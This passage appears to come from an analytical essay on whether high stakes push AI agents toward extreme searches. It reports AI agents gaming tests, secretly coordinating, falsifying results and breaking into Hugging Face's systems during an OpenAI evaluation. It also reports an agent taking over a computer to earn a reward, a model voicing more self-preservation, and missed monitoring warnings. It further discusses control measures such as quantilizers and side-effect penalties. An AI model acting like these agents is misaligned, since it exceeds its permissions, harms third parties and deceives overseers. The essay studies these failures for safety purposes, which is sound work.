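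Gema and colleagues designed these questions to expose the problem, and on standard arithmetic tests the models stayed accurate however long they reasoned. But longer reasoning can also hurt on ordinary questions. Some of the controllers that Wen and colleagues trained allowed longer reasoning and got worse results on a mathematics exam. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps little or not at all, and sometimes hurts, on questions that depend on factual knowledge, which makes sense because a model can't work out a fact it never learned.

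An agent that knew further reasoning would make its answer worse should stop even if computation were free, so this limit would remain as prices fell. It is a weak safeguard, however, because a confused agent can still do harm and developers have strong reasons to fix the problem. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), researchers rewarded models that answer questions about sound for the quality of their reasoning as well as for their answers. Before this training, longer reasoning made accuracy collapse, and afterwards it helped up to a point. The best results came with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning, so even the improved model had little use for a large budget.

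Gema and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more desire for self-preservation when it reasoned for longer, which bears more directly on the fear that longer searches bring out unwanted behaviour. The model was answering written questions, and it may not have acted on its answers given the chance.

### Agents that plan their own computation

Better guidance can extend a search further than a large increase in computing power. Suppose an agent can examine a million sequences and has 10 options at each step. It can look six steps ahead, or nine with a thousand times the computation. If it learned to recognize the three options worth considering at each step, it could look more than 12 steps ahead on its original budget. Without that guidance, it would need nearly four million times as much computation to look that far.

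Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, tested a form of guidance for language-model agents at Meta. One part of their agent, the controller, decides what to compute, and other parts, the workers, do it. The controller repeats four stages:

1. It updates a short account of what the agent has learned so far.
2. It proposes several possible next steps. It doesn't see the remaining budget at this stage, so it is less likely to rule out expensive ideas too early.
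3. It judges which proposal is worth its cost.
4. It gives the workers instructions and any earlier results they need, or stops and submits an answer.

This comes closer to the first premise than most language-model agents do, although the controller judges value and cost in words instead of calculating them. The researchers compared it with a "direct control" agent that had the same workers but chose each action in a single call to the model, after reading the whole history of the work. Both kinds of agent had to rebuild computer programs that they could run but not read. The table shows the average share of hidden tests that the rebuilt programs passed:

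| Model | Type of agent | Budget of 400 calls | Budget of 1,200 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Planning | 64.1% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Direct control | About 64% | 63.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Planning | 56.6% | 67.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Direct control | 62.7% | 65.3% |

With the small budget, planning used calls that the agent needed for the work itself, and with Opus 4.8 the planning agent did clearly worse than the direct-control agent. With the large budget, it did better, partly because it kept working. The direct-control agent with GPT-5.5 used only about 18% of its 1,200 calls, while the planning agents used around 90% or more. But persistence can't explain everything, because the direct-control agent with Opus 4.8 doubled its calls between the small and large budgets and gained less than three points.

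The comparison has other weaknesses. Dahal and colleagues matched the budgets by number of calls, but one call can use far more tokens than another. They also changed the agent's memory and planning method together, so the results don't show which change mattered.

The larger budget changed how the planning agent worked as well as how much it did. With GPT-5.5, tripling the budget led to more than 2.5 times as many pieces of work and nearly four times as many links between earlier and later pieces. Building on earlier results resembles repeated revision, which can take a model much further from its default than choosing among separate answers. Dahal and colleagues didn't measure whether the rebuilt programs became more unusual, so this supports the third premise only indirectly.

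Planning didn't always help, even with a large budget. On a set of chess problems, the planning agent did worse than the direct-control agent. After a first look at the records, the researchers suspect that the planning agent kept rechecking correct answers until it rejected them.

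## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and whose stakes set the search

A strange solution did no harm in the Erdős test, because the checking program accepted only real proofs. Two months earlier, hundreds of OpenAI agents in a different test looked for ways to fool the checks, and broke into another company's systems to find out how the checks worked. The agents were after a test score, but a real company's security was at stake for people. The incident therefore tests the fifth premise, that what is high-stakes for the AI is high-stakes for people.

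### Seven hundred agents and a test score

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could break into software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an unreleased research model it had trained to be persistent. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to isolate from the internet and from one another.

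*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the agents behaved. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave messages for each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, largely about how to cheat. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's computing systems.

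Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't do. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30% to 40% of the tasks, the flaw gives no way to reach the hidden data. Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to produce passing answers anyway. But they believed a scoring program would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to find records at Hugging Face that would show how the scoring worked.

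The agents were wrong about the scoring. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had, and the attack added nothing to their scores. This doesn't contradict the first premise, because an agent decides whether to continue based on what it expects to gain. Submitting an answer ended an agent's run, so no agent could test its belief about the scoring and then continue.

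Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It judged that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in task solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping other agents or the group. It classed understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI instead describes the agents as looking for solutions. The disagreement matters little for the fifth premise, since an agent with either motive is pursuing a test score.

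### What the reports show about effort

Many agents ran for several days, and their records often contain millions of tokens. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board when they worked with higher reasoning effort and on harder tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. If every task counted equally towards the score, this difference came from difficulty, not stakes. Similarly, Cyert and March's firms look far from current practice only when their ordinary remedies have failed.

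The link with reasoning effort somewhat supports the third premise, that more search yields stranger candidates. But an agent that runs for longer also has more time to come across a message board. Most of the 700 agents didn't think of the attack themselves. A few found the way in, others copied it, and more than 90% of those active on the board soon joined. An agent that has hardly searched can therefore pick up an idea that takes a long search to find.

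Neither report tests the second premise, that higher stakes make further computation more valuable, because neither compares runs of the same task in which passing was worth different amounts. OpenAI set the token budgets, and it gave some agents far more tokens than its customers can use, to measure the most the models could do. OpenAI removed the budget sizes from the investigators' report, so readers can't work out how much computation went into the attack.

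It isn't certain what the agents were trying to maximize. Some deliberately ended their own runs to get information for the others. One with a very large budget left reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It believed it had already spoiled its chance of passing, so it had little to lose, but an agent that cared only about its own score would also have had nothing to gain. OpenAI had trained its models to work together in some settings, which may explain this behaviour.

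The evidence has other weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read about 1,300 transcripts, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Their agreement with OpenAI also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI studied this itself and reports that cheating and attempts to get round technical limits became more common during training, which sometimes rewarded them.

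### What high stakes mean for a machine

A utility function gives each outcome a number so that the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. These numbers have no natural scale. If we multiply them all by 1,000, including any penalty for computing, the agent makes exactly the same choices. We therefore can't say that the test mattered less to the agents than the break-in did to people, or that a pass is worth less to an agent than a patient's life is to a doctor.

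We can compare the value that the agent's objective assigns to an outcome with the penalty it assigns to computing. As in the simple models, only the ratio of the two affects how far the agent should search, so the stakes for an AI are high only relative to its own computing penalty. An agent that gains nothing by saving tokens has an extremely high ratio until its budget runs out, even if its task is trivial.

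The fifth premise is therefore a claim about which decisions have a high ratio. It holds if the ratio tends to be higher where people have more at stake. The table gives examples of how the two can match or come apart:

| | Little at stake for people | A lot at stake for people |
|---|---|---|
| **Little at stake under the AI's objective** | A writing assistant scored on accuracy chooses a font | A delivery agent scored on speed chooses between a route past a school and one that takes two seconds longer |
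| **A lot at stake under the AI's objective** | An agent that passes only if a practice post shows a certain time tries to set the time | An agent scored on how well a drug shrinks tumours chooses which compound patients will receive |

If the premise were true, nearly all decisions would resemble choosing a font or choosing a drug. The delivery agent has almost no reason to think about its decision, so the risk is that it will be careless, not that it will find a strange solution. The agent with the practice post has good reason to search widely, even though nobody cares about the result.

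That example is real and comes from OpenAI's training runs. The agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site, and the post had to show a particular time. The site offered no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself full control of the computer and changed the time, which earned it a reward. In another run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents it couldn't open. After long reasoning, it tried and failed to break through OpenAI's internal software to reach the internet.

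So extreme solutions can appear in routine work when computing is cheap enough. Routine tasks are also far more common than important ones. If an agent does 1,000 routine tasks for every important one, and each routine task is a hundred times less likely to produce an extreme solution, the routine tasks will still produce ten times as many.

The two kinds of stakes may match to some extent, because people write the objectives and pay for the computing, and they have more reason to do both carefully when a task is important. But trained models respond very little to how many points a question is worth, and common training methods rescale rewards, which can make a practice post count as much as anything else.

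The Hugging Face attack is hard to place in the table. People had little at stake in whether any one agent passed its task, and the decision became serious only because of what the agents found in their search. Someone sorting the tasks by importance beforehand would probably have called these routine.

### When the objective leaves something out

A longer search for a higher score harms people only if the score leaves out or misjudges something they value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a world where people value several attributes, and limited resources mean that raising one can require lowering another. They prove that if an agent's objective includes only some of these attributes and the agent settles on a final state, every attribute the objective omits ends up at its lowest possible level.

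This isn't always bad for people, because the gains elsewhere may be larger. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under certain conditions, total value will fall below any level you choose if a neglected attribute can fall far enough. Roughly, the conditions are that the world can't stay good while any one attribute grows or shrinks without limit.

A simplified version of one of their examples, a website that recommends content, shows how the loss arises. The owner cares equally about advertising revenue and the well-being of the site's community, and the squares of the two can't add up to more than 100. The agent's objective counts only revenue.

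| Revenue | Community well-being | Total value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (start) | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

The first change helps the owner, because revenue rises by 4 and well-being falls by only 1.8. The last change raises revenue by 0.4 and lowers well-being by 2.8. If the agent deducts 1 point for the computation needed to find each change, it will stop at a revenue of 9.6, which leaves the owner better off than at the start. If revenue counts three times as much in the agent's objective and the deduction stays the same, the last change is worth 1.2 points, so the agent will make it and leave the owner worse off than at the start.

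In this example, the last part of the search raises the score least and harms people most. A limit on search is therefore valuable, but higher stakes remove it.

The ExploitGym score likewise did not include Hugging Face's security. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", although the agents took them hoping to pass. The models gave some weight to people's likely objections. Many acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds, at least one refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. But Wijk and colleagues found that such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One agent concluded, "We should continue," after reasoning that its task was impossible and others were taking part.

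### Human review that rises with the stakes

People usually check important work more carefully, which could offset a wider search. For example, suppose an agent produces an extreme solution in 1% of routine tasks and 10% of important ones. If reviewers catch 20% of these solutions in routine work and 95% in important work, extreme solutions get through in 0.8% of routine tasks but only 0.5% of important ones. Important tasks would then be safer than routine ones, even though the first four premises all held.

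However, people can only adjust their review to the stakes they expect. OpenAI regarded the evaluation as routine and ran it without several of the safeguards it uses in its products. On June 27, an alert led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were already using an improvised message board, and the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On July 5, OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator access to one of its internal services. It made repairs and resumed testing two days later. It didn't find evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face until July 20, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

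Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. The company acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

Reviewing an agent's actions avoids having to predict which tasks will become important. In OpenAI's auto-review system, a second model checks actions that need special permissions before the agent can take them. In preliminary tests on records of the attack, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. But recognizing a known attack afterwards may be easier than stopping a new one. A reviewer also needs accurate records, and at least 96 of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained results that agents had falsified, although the examples they found were small and obvious tests.

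People can also revise the objective itself. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in theory, a person who regularly updates the agent's objective to suit the current situation can keep gaining from its work. For instance, the website's owner could let the agent raise revenue to about 7 and then tell it to protect well-being. Such reviews would have to be frequent, because the agents at Hugging Face went from running commands on one machine to administrator-level access across several systems in less than 13 hours.

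### Three ways to break the link between stakes and search

The simplest proposal is a fixed limit on search, whatever the stakes. Such a limit would worsen results most in important decisions. In the model with exponential scores, an agent facing stakes a hundred times the original would reach an expected score of about 5.2 with a limit of 100 draws, compared with 10.2 with no limit. People would therefore be tempted to raise the limit in the decisions where, according to the argument, it is most needed.

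The Hugging Face incident suggests a more serious objection, that limiting each agent doesn't limit what a group of agents can do. The agent that started the main message board passed its findings to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents together reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

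A quantilizer, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, ranks ordinary actions by their scores and picks one at random from the best share, such as the top 1%. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the ranking unchanged, so higher stakes don't affect the choice. Picking from the top 1% makes any action at most 100 times as likely as usual. If people asked to fill a cauldron would flood the building once in a million attempts, the quantilizer would do so at most once in 10,000.

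The main objection is that this protection depends on which actions count as ordinary. Suppose a task is impossible to do honestly, and one ordinary attempt in 1,000 passes by cheating while the rest fail. All the cheating attempts will be in the top 1%, so the quantilizer will cheat 10% of the time. If its baseline for ordinary behaviour had come from the agents on OpenAI's message board during the attack, joining in would have counted as ordinary.

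The third proposal is to penalize side effects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a version by Armstrong and Levinstein that compares the likely states of the world with those expected if the agent had never existed, and heavily penalizes large differences. The penalty brings neglected attributes back into the objective without anyone having to list them.

But even with a fixed penalty, higher stakes can make the agent's solution more extreme. Suppose the website's agent loses one point for each point that well-being falls. If a point of revenue is also worth one point to the agent, it will choose about 7.1 of each, which is the best result for the owner. If revenue becomes ten times as important to the agent and the penalty stays the same, it will choose a revenue of 9.95 and a well-being of 1.0. The total is then 10.9, less than the 11.8 the owner started with. Because utility has no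 natural scale, a designer can't tell whether a penalty is large without knowing everything else in the agent's objective and how heavily it is weighted.

An absolute ban on side effects would avoid this problem, but it is fully open to the main objection to penalties, which is that useful actions also change the world. On the website, every gain in revenue lowers well-being at least slightly, so an agent forbidden to lower well-being would have to leave everything as it was.
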